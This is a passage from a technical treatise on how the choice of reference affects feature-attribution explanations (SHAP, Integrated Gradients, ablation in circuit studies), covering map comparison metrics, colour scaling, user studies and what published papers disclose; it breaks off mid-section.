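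The simulated rankings are more informative about individual cases. For applicant 187, the researchers averaged the Kendall distance (the number of reversed pairs) over all ten comparisons. Sets of five simulated rankings differed by at least this much on average 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the median applicant. Applicant 187's rankings are therefore unusually unstable, although the exact percentage depends on $q$, the number of features and the number of runs.

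Repeated runs against one reference differ only through sampling noise, so their agreement also seems to be a better baseline for judging reference sensitivity than any simulation.

### Image maps

An attribution for an image has tens of thousands of scores, and their positions matter. Spearman's correlation over pixels ignores position, so scrambling the pixels of both maps in the same way would not change it. Pixels with scores near zero, which make up most of a typical map, also distort it badly. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of an image. The two pairs differ in method as well as feature size, so feature size may explain only part of the gap.

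The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes position into account. Engineers developed it to measure how much compression damages a picture. It compares small windows, $u$ and $v$, at the same place in the two maps:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + c_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average scores in each window, $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{uv}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The result for the two maps is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 when the maps are identical.

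Because of the constants, two blank windows also score 1. If 90 per cent of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have nothing in common, the average is still about 0.9. The index also depends on how the analyst scales the maps, since scaling each map to its own maximum removes any difference in overall strength.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (*SAM*, 2020) studied seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They changed one setting at a time and compared each new map with the map at the default setting, using structural similarity, pixel-rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions. One setting was a blur radius, which they set to 5, 10 and 30. It is a completion operator in the sense used here, because it belongs to a method that looks for the smallest region whose blurring removes the classification. For one photograph, which they chose as an extreme case, the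 similarity between maps was 0.27 on an ordinary network and 0.85 on a network trained to resist small changes to its input.

They also slid a square patch across the picture to hide one part at a time, and varied its width from 5 to 53 pixels. Changing the width changes the features but not the filler. On average, it altered the maps more than changing the blur method's random seed or SmoothGrad's sample size did. Small patches gave blank maps for large objects, and large patches exaggerated the area of small objects.

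Bansal and colleagues scored each map on how well it located the main object. For the ordinary networks, the score for a single photograph typically varied by about half its mean value as the settings changed, but the average score over the whole dataset hid much of this variation. If a new blur radius improves the map for one photograph and worsens it for another, the average can stay the same, even though the person who receives the second map gets a different explanation.

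Smoothing can also raise structural similarity without any real agreement. In one example, the similarity between a map from an ordinary network and a map from the noise-resistant network was 0.52 for the plain slopes. It rose to 0.74 when the ordinary network's map was smoothed with 800 noisy copies, although neither network had changed. An analyst who blurs or smooths maps before comparing them should therefore say so, and should also calculate the similarity between maps of unrelated predictions for comparison.

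### What to print

Using the three references from the earlier table (the average accepted applicant, the most similar accepted applicant and the average of all applicants), a complete entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scores ranked | Absolute scores, all four features |
| Ties | None (average ranks if any occur) |
| Spearman's correlation | Mean 0.2; lowest −0.4, between average accepted and average of all |
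| Top-two Jaccard overlap, *k* fixed in advance | Mean 0.56; lowest 0.33, in both comparisons with the average of all |
| Signs | *c* changes; *a*, *b* and *d* hold |
| Yardstick: repeated runs | 1 on both measures, since the scores are exact |
| Yardstick: random orders | 0 for Spearman's correlation, 0.39 for the overlap |

The mean correlation of 0.2 describes only one comparison well, the one between the most similar accepted applicant and the average of all applicants. The two accepted references have a correlation of 0.8, and the average accepted applicant and the average of all applicants have one of −0.4. Adding near-copies of a reference would raise the mean, as it would top-k counts, but would barely change the lowest value. However, the lowest value tends to fall as the set grows, just as a band tends to widen, so the entry should name the pair that produced it.

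*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) is one of the few papers to use such statistics on references. It ranks 10,000 agents under each of three references and reports top-10 and top-100 Jaccard overlaps, along with Kendall's and Spearman's correlations, over five seeds. The rankings from the zero reference and the population average agreed almost perfectly on all four measures, and the paper concludes that either reference is a valid choice. It describes the third, a snapshot of the first day, as more sensitive to daily fluctuations and includes it "for completeness". A summary that mentioned only the first two references would suggest that the choice made no difference.

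High agreement between the rankings from two references shows that the choice between them made little difference to the order. Even if the rankings agree perfectly, both attributions may misrepresent the model. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found low Kendall correlations between most attribution methods on text classifiers. They urged researchers to stop using rank correlation to judge the quality of attention-based explanations, partly because no method is an established standard for the others, and the same is true of references.

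Some papers use a cut-off on the correlation to decide whether two rankings agree, and the result can depend heavily on the cut-off chosen. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares explanations of different models that make the same predictions. The share of model pairs that disagree is 18 per cent with a cut-off of 0.3 for Spearman's correlation, 35 per cent with 0.5, and 58 per cent with 0.7. A report that labels two references as "in agreement" should print the correlation next to the label, so that readers can apply their own cut-off.

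## Showing attribution maps side by side

An analyst can print attribution maps side by side, one for each reference, to show where they differ. A correlation or structural similarity score only measures how much they differ overall. Readers judge the printed maps by eye, so the colour scale, captions and choice of examples affect what they conclude.

### One temperature map, four references

In January 2023, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, published a panel of this kind. They had trained a small neural network on 70 climate simulations. It takes a map of one year's surface temperatures, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimates the global average temperature without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For the year 2022 in a simulation the network had not seen, it returned 15.4 °C. They explained this prediction against four references:

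| Reference | Prediction for the reference | Difference to divide up | Question | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | The zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than 1850–80? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
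| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas matter a great deal when the reference is 1850–80 but not when it is zero, while many parts of the deep tropics stand out only when it is zero. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave nearly identical maps for each reference. A network with 12 hidden layers instead of two also produced very similar results.

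Each map should have its entry from the third column of the table printed above it. The scores against 2025 are small because they add up to only 0.3 °C, and a reader who doesn't know this could mistake the pale map for a weak or failed explanation. A caption for the second map might read: "Reference: average of 1850–80. Predictions: 15.4 °C for the input, 14.1 °C for the reference. The scores add up to 1.3 °C."

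Mamalakis and colleagues also printed a map of the input minus each reference. Such a map is worth including because a region can score near zero either because its values are close to the reference or because the network makes little use of it. The high latitudes warmed strongly between 1850–80 and 2022, yet their scores are negligible. Likewise, the strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific in 2025 shows up clearly in the difference map but not in the attribution. In both cases, the values differ from the reference, but the network makes little use of the difference. The researchers suggest that it has learned not to rely on regions with large natural swings, although they did not test this for the high latitudes.

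The other reason, closeness to the reference, explains the near-zero scores that Higgs and colleagues found around their left-lobe reference in the Lorenz-63 system. They marked the reference with a white star on the plot, so a reader can see which states lie close to it. For a photograph, a report can print the reference image next to the map. If the reference is a sample of many images, the panel can show a few chosen at random and give the total number.

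### How colour scales hide and create differences

Plotting software often stretches the colours of each map to fit that map's own largest score. The four-feature loan model shows what this does to a comparison. Suppose we draw each feature as a square, with a stronger colour for a larger absolute score:

| | Average accepted | Most similar accepted | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute score | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
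| Score of *b* | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Colour strength of *b*, separate scales | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| Colour strength of *b*, shared scale | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Score of *c* | 6 | 2.4 | −3 |
| Colour strength of *c*, separate scales | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Colour strength of *c*, shared scale | 100% | 40% | 50% |

When each map has its own scale, feature *c* looks equally strong against both accepted applicants, although its score falls from 6 to 2.4. Feature *b* looks strongest against the most similar accepted applicant, although its score is lowest there. A shared scale, set by the largest absolute score in the whole panel, avoids both errors.

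A shared scale doesn't always work. In the climate study, the sum of the scores against zero is about fifty times the sum against 2025, so on a single scale the 2025 map would be almost blank. Mamalakis and colleagues used a scale five times as wide for the zero reference as for the other three. This makes the patterns visible, but the same shade of red stands for a score five times as large in the top row. Readers can allow for this only by checking the numbers on the colour bars.

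When the totals differ this much, the analyst can print two labelled rows of maps, one with a shared scale to compare sizes and one with separate scales to compare patterns. Dividing each map by its own prediction difference instead would reverse the signs whenever that difference is negative. For example, a region that scores −0.1 °C against 2025 would show a positive share of 33 per cent.

Maps with positive and negative scores need a scale with two colours and a neutral shade at zero. The scores in the four-feature example run from −3 to 6. If the software spreads the colours evenly over that range, the neutral shade falls at 1.5, and the score of 1 for *a* against the average accepted applicant takes the colour of a negative score. A scale from −6 to 6 puts the neutral shade at zero.

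### Clipping and smoothing

A few extreme scores can leave the rest of a map nearly colourless. Analysts therefore often clip the scores, giving every score beyond a limit the same colour as the limit. Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps*, studied a model that labels points in a three-dimensional laser scan of Paris streets as buildings, vegetation, road markings and other classes. They had to clip the scores because some gradients became enormous and a few points scored far higher than the rest.

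They chose the clipping limits from the distribution of the absolute scores. When they compared the original maps with maps from deliberately scrambled networks, they kept the limits of the originals, which is also the right rule for comparing references. Their vegetation map highlights many points on nearby structures, and they think the clipping limit is probably the cause. A different limit might therefore have changed which objects appear to matter.

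*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a 2020 Distill article, clips its maps at the 99th percentile. In a map of 50,000 pixels, the 500 highest scores would share one colour. Computing the percentile separately for each map also rescales each map separately, which causes the same errors as before. The caption should give the limit as a score, not only as a percentile, along with the share of pixels beyond it.

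Smoothing can also make maps look more alike, so an analyst who smooths them should use the same radius for the whole panel, state that radius, and keep the unsmoothed maps available.

### Maps without signs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applied Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, an image classifier, and showed the results for four ImageNet photographs. In the interactive article, readers can pick a colour from the picture as the reference and watch the pixels of that colour go dark, adjust the blur with a slider, or switch between one random reference and an average over many.

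These maps cannot show whether a score changes sign, because they plot the absolute value of the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue scores. A pixel that scores 0.3 against one reference and −0.3 against another looks the same in both maps. A pixel can also disappear if its channel scores cancel out, such as 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue. The article's text does not report any sign changes between references either, so the article is evidence that the reference changes which pixels stand out, but not that it turns evidence for a class into evidence against it.

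The article is also relevant to the 2022 preprint by Mamalakis and colleagues, who argue that a classifier needs only one reference because its classes already define the contrast. That reference should carry no information, so that it favours no class. Although a classifier may raise fewer scientific questions than a climate model, its maps still depend on the choice of reference. A black image, a blurred image and random noise are all attempts at an image without information, but they produce maps that highlight different pixels.

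Higgs and colleagues also removed the signs in their main Lorenz-63 maps. Their network forecasts three variables from three inputs, which gives nine scores for each state. For each input, they summed the absolute scores over the three outputs and coloured thousands of states by the total. They print the signed scores in an appendix, and these show that *y* matters largely through its effect on the forecast of *z*, which is not visible in the totals.

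Their results also show that attributions can look more alike without signs. The network's plain slopes were almost uncorrelated with the scores from methods that have a built-in reference, such as slope times input (−0.08 to 0.02). After Higgs and colleagues removed the signs, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. They compared methods, but the same can happen when comparing references, because taking absolute values removes every disagreement about direction.

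In the same appendix, Higgs and colleagues redraw their SHAP maps using, as the background for each state, real states within a fixed distance of it. With the average state as reference, *y* was clearly the most important input. With nearby states as background, *x* and *y* both became important around the region where trajectories switch between the lobes, and the maps resembled those of the plain slopes. They explain that SHAP with a local background measures how the forecast depends on small, realistic changes to the current state, which is close to what a slope measures. These alternative maps are many pages away from the ones they should be compared with, and a panel would put both in the same figure.

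Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues plotted absolute scores on a one-directional colour scale and signed scores on a two-colour scale. The absolute maps highlighted buildings and road markings much as a person would expect. The signed maps showed strongly positive and strongly negative points mixed together in the same places, with no obvious pattern.

They then removed up to 80 per cent of the points, starting with the highest scores. When they ranked the points by absolute score, the model's average probability for the class fell, as it should. When they ranked by signed score, the probability rose. They conclude that Integrated Gradients finds the influential points but fails to tell positive from negative influence. But they approximated the integral with only seven points on the line, though Sundararajan and colleagues had found that 20 to 300 are usually needed. A poor approximation might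 explain some of the wrong signs, so an analyst should check completeness before drawing a signed map.

Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues used three references: all zeros, random points, and an input optimised to make the model as uncertain as possible between the classes. The removal tests gave different results for each, and they call the method unstable with respect to the reference. They report that the maps differed too, but every map in the main text uses the zero reference, which did best in the removal tests. Readers of the main text therefore cannot see how the maps change with the reference.

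### Marking where the maps change

Several detailed maps are hard to compare by eye, even with a shared scale, so an analyst can add two summary maps to help.

The first map shows the sign of each region's score. Single pixels often score so close to zero that noise can flip their sign, so it helps to add up the scores within regions of the input. The sums still satisfy completeness. The analyst then gives each region one of four colours: positive against every reference, negative against every reference, changing sign, or too close to zero to tell. The threshold for the last group comes from repeated runs, or from the approximation error if the method uses no random sampling.

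The second map counts how often each region is among the most important. If "most important" means the top 5 per cent of each map's area, every map contributes the same area to the count, however large its scores are. With a fixed score threshold, the map with the largest prediction difference would dominate the count. As with top-k counts for tables, the caption should name the references.

Both summaries work best within one contrast. In the climate study, most scores are positive against 1850–80 and negative against 2070–2100, because 2022 is warmer than the first period and cooler than the second. A sign map of those two references would show a change of sign over most of the globe, although the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the North Pacific are important in both attributions. Comparing 1850–80 with, say, 1860–90 would be more useful, because both references address the same question and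 any change of sign would cast doubt on the answer.

### Choosing the inputs to show

A panel has room for only a few inputs, and the choice of inputs can make the reference seem to matter very little or a great deal. The Distill article shows four photographs, all of which the network classified correctly and confidently, and acknowledges that four are too few to judge a reference by. Mamalakis and colleagues show one year from one simulation. Higgs and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because their system has only three variables, so one plot can show thousands of states.

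For larger inputs, the analyst can explain a random sample of, say, 200 images against every reference and sort them by their lowest rank agreement between any two references. The panel then shows the image in the middle of the list and the ones a tenth of the way from either end. This rule gives a typical case, a sensitive one and a stable one, and prevents the analyst from choosing images that suit them. If a particular image must be included because someone contests the decision, its caption can give its position in the list.

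Choosing the reference with the most convincing map can mislead, as an example in the Distill article shows. It uses handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of a small patch in the top left corner indicates the digit. A network trained on these pictures was more than 99 per cent accurate and relied heavily on the patch. Expected Gradients, with training images as references, highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digit instead, and a person judging the two maps by eye would have chosen that one.

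### What readers do with several explanations

A careful panel is useful only if readers can understand it. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven machine-learning developers, each of whom saw a model that predicted either income or the risk of death. The first notebook ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP score over the training data, which is the usual summary. The second added three other rankings based on the same scores: by their full range, by their range without the extreme 5 per cent at each end, and by how often a feature was in the top three for a person in the data.

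Ranking features by average score could give a very different order from ranking them by how often they reached the top three. In the income model, capital gain had the third-highest average score but was in the top three for only 20 per cent of people. Working hours had a much lower average but were in the top three for 34 per cent.

Most participants had described the model confidently after the first notebook, usually in terms of three to five features. When they saw four rankings, they began to doubt their answers. One said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. Five of the seven said they would investigate where the rankings disagreed. One traced the high average for capital gain to outliers, and another noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant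 missing or mistyped data.

The first notebook already contained most of this information in plots of every feature's full distribution of scores. Okeson and colleagues conclude that it was not prominent enough to reduce participants' overconfidence. For attributions, this is an argument for printing the other references in the main figure, since readers may not look for them in a data file or an appendix.

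The most common complaint was about time. One participant, a research scientist, said that people in industry are often too busy to explore alternatives, even if they should. Two participants tried to "flatten" the rankings back into one list by keeping the features that ranked highly in all of them. Readers of a panel of maps may well do the same. A sign map also combines the maps into one, but it uses a stated rule.

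Everyone in the study saw the single ranking first, so some of the new doubt may have come from being asked the same questions twice. The study also did not measure whether participants understood the models better afterwards. Their doubt increased, but nobody knows whether they doubted the claims that were actually wrong.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did measure accuracy. In their 2026 study, they recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each case came with the model's score and either no explanation or a chart of the four largest Shapley scores, computed under one of eight definitions. Participants decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

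No definition reliably improved their decisions, but several made them more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional scores raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, and scores against the average input raised them by 49 per cent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without helping them to judge it.

Two of the eight definitions differed only in their fixed reference, which was either all zeros or the average input. The odds that participants would call an explanation clear were 0.57 times the overall average with the zero reference and 1.17 times with the average input. Participants were also more confident with the average input, but that difference was small relative to its standard error. Their decisions were about equally accurate with either reference, so an organisation that picks a reference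 because users find it clear is not necessarily giving them a better explanation.

Neither study tested the effect of disclosing reference sensitivity. The developers saw several summaries of one set of scores, all computed against the same background. The reviewers saw one definition at a time and never learned that another would have given different scores. The studies suggest that one explanation can produce unearned confidence and that several can reduce it, but they don't show whether a panel would help people reject the right claims.

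The risk of overload also depends on the reader. An auditor with a day to examine a model can study every map, its reference and its colour bar, but a fraud analyst with a queue of cases probably can't. Shown six maps, the analyst might distrust all of them, including the regions that change little from map to map. It may be enough to show the analyst one map with a named reference and a sentence such as "The sign of this region changes when the comparison is with all customers", and to keep the panel one click away.

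An experiment could show some people one map, others the map with the sentence, and others the full panel, and then ask which of several statements about the model hold for every reference. The sentence or the panel is worth the extra reading time if it makes people doubt only the statements that fail for some references. If people doubt all the statements equally, the display has made them less confident without helping them tell which statements hold.

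## What published papers disclose

Readers can judge how much an attribution depends on its reference only if the authors publish more than the scores. Full disclosure takes four steps:

1. Name the reference, with its completion operator and the size of any background sample.
2. Justify it with a reason that concerns the question or the data.
3. Vary it by repeating the explanation with a different reference or operator.
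4. Quantify the change, for instance with a range for each feature or a rank agreement.

Some authors skip a step, for example by trying several references without justifying any of them. Redrawing a background from the same data measures only sampling noise, so it doesn't count as varying the reference.

### A checklist that stops at one reference

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions:

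| Item | What the authors should report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data and the exact output they explain |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display |
| R3 | The reference, or the distribution it comes from and the number of samples |
| R4 | The value function, or the rule for altering inputs |
| R5 | The path or the coalition sampling, with the number of steps or samples |
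| R6 | The mathematical guarantees that the method has and lacks |
| R7 | Approximation error, sample sizes, random seeds and variance |
| R8 | Whether the scores change after scrambling the model's weights or training labels |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that apply to this case |

R3 and R4 cover the naming of the reference and the completion operator. No item requires a second reference, which fits the authors' view that dependence on a stated reference is correct behaviour. R7 concerns sampling noise. The stability measures they suggest for R9 include max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves slightly and the reference stays fixed. R10 comes closest to covering dependence on the reference, because the authors list sensitivity to the reference among known weaknesses.

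Even so, their own example for Integrated Gradients doesn't mention that weakness. It explains an image classifier using one reference, a copy of the input blurred by 30 pixels, with 200 steps along the path, and reports no alternative reference. Under R10, it lists flat gradients and unrealistic images along the path. Under R9, it gives an insertion score of 0.74 but doesn't name the filler, which the score depends on.

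In their other example, they explain a credit model with TreeSHAP, using 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and report "no sampling error". TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions, but sampling the reference rows still introduces error if the training data have more than 1,000 rows.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for authors and reviewers is a proposal, not a ratified standard. An eleventh item could be to repeat at least one explanation with another defensible reference and report the largest change.

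### A comparison in an appendix

In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) complete all four steps, though mostly in an appendix. They estimate Shapley values for neural operators, networks that take a whole physical field, such as a map of temperatures, and predict another. By default they set hidden cells to zero because they find the result easiest to interpret. The appendix compares this with using the average of the field.

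On two problems, the resulting maps showed almost no agreement, with a median Pearson correlation of −0.24 for Darcy flow (the seepage of a fluid through porous material) and −0.02 for diffusion–sorption (in which a dissolved substance spreads and sticks to its surroundings). Sampling noise is unlikely to be the cause, because each map used about 300,000 model evaluations, and Integrated Gradients, which uses no random sampling, had a median correlation of at least 0.955 with these maps under either reference.

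The difference for Darcy flow has a physical cause. A cell with zero permeability blocks fluid, so with the zero reference the important cells are the ones near the explained point that let fluid reach it. With the average reference, fluid can flow everywhere, so the whole field contributes.

Stiller and colleagues therefore recommend an average as the reference for quantities such as permeability, but the Darcy-flow results in their full comparison of methods use zero. A reader could not detect the problem from the faithfulness scores, which on the finest grid were 0.950 for their method with the zero reference and 0.985 with the average. The climate study, by contrast, compared its four references in a main figure.

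### Several references, or mostly zero

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested several references in their main experiments. They adapted Integrated Gradients to score concepts that people recognise, such as stripes or the colour red. Their references included black and white images, an input that leaves the network undecided, and internal states without the concept. They measured how well the scores distinguished a network that needs a concept from one for which the concept is irrelevant. They expect the best reference to differ between applications. The test compares how well the references perform, but it doesn't measure how much the explanation of a single image changes when the reference changes.

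One of their formulas shows why a reader needs to know the reference. For the last layer of a two-class network, with the undecided input as reference, a concept's score is:

$$\left(\frac{v^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 (p - 0.5)$$

Here $v$ is the concept's direction inside the network, $w$ holds the layer's weights and $p$ is the predicted probability. The squared term cannot be negative, so if $p$ is above 0.5, even a concept that lowers the probability cannot have a negative score.

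In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks with known behaviour to test attribution methods. They derived the correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, "in most cases 0". For text they used an empty or white-space token, which they considered more natural and neutral than a vector of zeros.

In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would. Slope times input had a mean squared error of 11.9 on this test, while Integrated Gradients had no error. They suggest this is because slopes describe only local behaviour, but the reference is probably part of the cause. Slope times input always uses a zero reference, and both methods give a zero-valued feature no credit against that reference. The perfect result for Integrated Gradients therefore implies that it used a nonzero reference.

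### Medical papers and redrawn backgrounds

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that warns of deterioration in cardiac intensive care patients. A language model turns the leading SHAP scores into a short note for the physician, so the background partly determines which measurements the note mentions. The scores explain only one of the three models whose combined output triggers the alert, a detail that item R1 is meant to reveal.

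The background is 100 five-minute windows drawn at random from the training data. In that data, 4.4 per cent of windows come before a deterioration, so about four or five of the 100 do. Boulanger argues that a comparison with mostly stable patients suits a bedside explanation, and withdraws an earlier description of the sample as "representative".

Boulanger also redrew the background ten times at each of five sample sizes. The average overlap between top-five sets was 0.776 with 25 windows and 0.869 with 100, and larger samples added little. Boulanger interprets 0.869 as roughly one changed feature per redraw, but also calculates that an average of 4.65 of the five features stay the same, which means one feature changes in about a third of comparisons. A different reference might be windows from patients who later deteriorated, or the patient's own readings from the day before.

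*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (2026) reports much more noise. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues explained predictions of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer, using 30 patients as background. Across five backgrounds and 3,670 cases, the rank correlation between runs was 0.592 and the top-ten overlap was 0.433. Some of this variation probably arose because each run sampled only 300 coalitions for 79 features.

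In the paper's main comparison, the researchers' method had an average rank correlation of 0.439 with a single SHAP run per patient, which they call moderate agreement. Two SHAP runs had a correlation of only 0.592 with each other, so part of the disagreement between the methods is probably noise in SHAP.

Other medical papers disclose less. *Predicting progression events in multiple myeloma from routine blood work* (2025) names a background of 200 random training samples and justifies it only as following "best practices". The SHAP section of *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) does not name a background. The omission matters because the researchers used SHAP to check whether the model's reasoning carried over to other hospitals. If each hospital's own patients served as the background, the same model could give the same patient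 different SHAP values at two hospitals.

In finance, Hwang and colleagues complete all four steps on credit data, but they were studying the instability of explanations. Their paper is therefore weak evidence of what authors disclose when they use an explanation only to support another finding.

### Replacement values in language-model research

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar choice when they look for a *circuit*, a small set of internal parts that carries out a task. They disable parts and watch the model's output, replacing each disabled part's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or its value on another prompt (resample ablation). Sarpong and Commey leave these studies out of their survey because they score parts of the model rather than input features, but the replacement rule serves the same purpose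 as a completion operator.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) shows that authors can report such a check briefly. The model sees sums whose answers are one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and continues the pattern. The researchers disabled the attention heads they thought responsible in three ways, using zeros, averages over 100 ordinary sums, and values chosen for each prompt. Each time, the model gave the ordinary answer in every case, so accuracy on the shifted sums fell to 0 per cent.

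In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the choice of reference changed a finding. With resampled values, circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. With averages, the difference was not significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared. The paper concludes that the advantage depends on the resampled values and does not reflect real specialisation.

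This may be right, but the zero-ablation result is weak evidence for it. In the larger models, accuracy with zeros was at most 0.02, so it could hardly differ between bands. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with the results for averages, because accuracy in the larger models was already close to zero with only the shared core of the circuits in place. A second reference is informative only if the model still produces usable output with it.

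*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried four replacements on the small language model GPT-2: zeros, averages, values from other prompts, and random draws with a matching mean and spread. It drew each random replacement once and used it on both sides of a comparison, so differences between draws would not distort the result. It reports that its ranking of attention heads stays stable. A simpler method based on single ablations scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages.

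*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, uses mean ablation as its main method and zero ablation as a check. Replacing the selected heads with zeros still harmed the model. But when the researchers kept only a chosen set of heads, the results varied more with zero ablation. For several languages in one Llama model, a comparison set of heads preserved more accuracy than the paper's own circuit.

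Authors also differ in how they defend their main choice of reference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main results, though it calls that value arbitrary, and an appendix repeats the main experiments using averages instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines mean ablation precisely and uses it throughout.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses averages, but gives a specific reason. In one of its coding tasks, the two prompts in a pair share a variable name, so swapping values between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Using an average over many prompts reveals that part. The paper also reports that a stricter test was much harder to pass in early experiments.

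### The papers side by side

The table is illustrative. It includes several papers because they discuss the choice of reference, so it cannot show how common any practice is.

| Paper | Reference named | Reason given | Alternatives tried | Change measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiller and colleagues | Zero | Easiest to interpret | Average of the field | Correlation between maps |
| Schrouff and colleagues | Several | Neutral, or without the concept | Yes | Test score for each |
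| Lee and colleagues | Mostly zero; blank token for text | For text | None in the main text | No |
| Boulanger | 100 training windows | Typical patients suit the bedside | Redraws only | Noise only |
| Umbrico and colleagues | 30 patients | None with the SHAP settings | Redraws only | Noise only |
| *Predicting progression events in multiple myeloma from routine blood work* | 200 training samples | "Best practices" | None in the SHAP section | No |
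| *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* | Not in the SHAP section | No | None in the SHAP section | No |
| Hwang and colleagues | Random training rows | Common practice | Other sizes, k-means, all rows | Changes in the top three |
| *Function Induction and Task Generalization* | Values for each prompt | Not with the check | Zero, mean | Accuracy, identical each time |
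| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Resampled values | Not with the check | Zero, mean | Accuracy and significance |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Four replacements | To test dependence on the operator | Yes | Score for each |
| *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* | Mean | Not with the check | Zero | Score for each |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Mean | Finds more of the circuit | Stricter test, early results only | No figures with the argument |

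### What reviews count

There seems to be no published count of how many SHAP or saliency papers state their reference. Several reviews have examined large groups of papers, but they count other things:

- *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) covers 36 studies, of which about 21 used SHAP. It tallies the explanation methods and the ways of splitting the data.
- *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026) found explanation methods in 22 of 65 studies, and 21 of the 22 used SHAP. It records the types of plot and the number of features in them.
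- *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found explanation methods in 64 studies of sepsis in intensive care, most often SHAP. The studies usually ranked features for the whole dataset and did not explain individual patients.
- *CLE-SH* (2024) looked at how medical papers use SHAP. It found that 81.8 per cent had no dependence plot, which shows how a feature's score changes with its value, and that only one paper applied statistics to the scores.

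*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. It judged that 77 of them (42.5 per cent) interpreted the scores in a problematic way, such as treating a positive score as evidence that a variable increases the outcome in the real world. This error is different from leaving out the reference, but the two can compound each other, as when an author writes that debt "increases default" without mentioning the model or the comparison with a reference.

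A review could fill this gap by adding four columns to its data sheet, one for each step. It should record redrawn backgrounds separately, so that it doesn't count noise checks as comparisons of references. It should also note whether the information appears in the main text, in an appendix or only in the code.

### Clinical reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have guidelines for reporting AI studies, including TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, STARD-AI for diagnostic tests and CLAIM for medical imaging. Researchers can state that they followed one of these guidelines without disclosing the reference they used for feature attribution.

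*Association between clinical characteristics within 6 h of ICU admission* (2026) states that it strictly follows TRIPOD, the guideline that TRIPOD+AI updates. Its SHAP section explains what a Shapley value is but names no background data. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (2026) cites TRIPOD+AI and gives 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for each feature's importance. Its explainability section names no background data either, so a reader can see how precise the estimates are but not what they compare each patient with.

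Papers on tree models may also report no background because they used none. TreeSHAP can instead use the counts of training cases stored in the trees. Authors who use these counts should say so, because the training data still determine the comparison.

### Why authors stop early

Lack of space cannot explain an unnamed reference, since "200 random training samples" takes four words. Even a full disclosure can be short. For the four-feature loan model, it might read:

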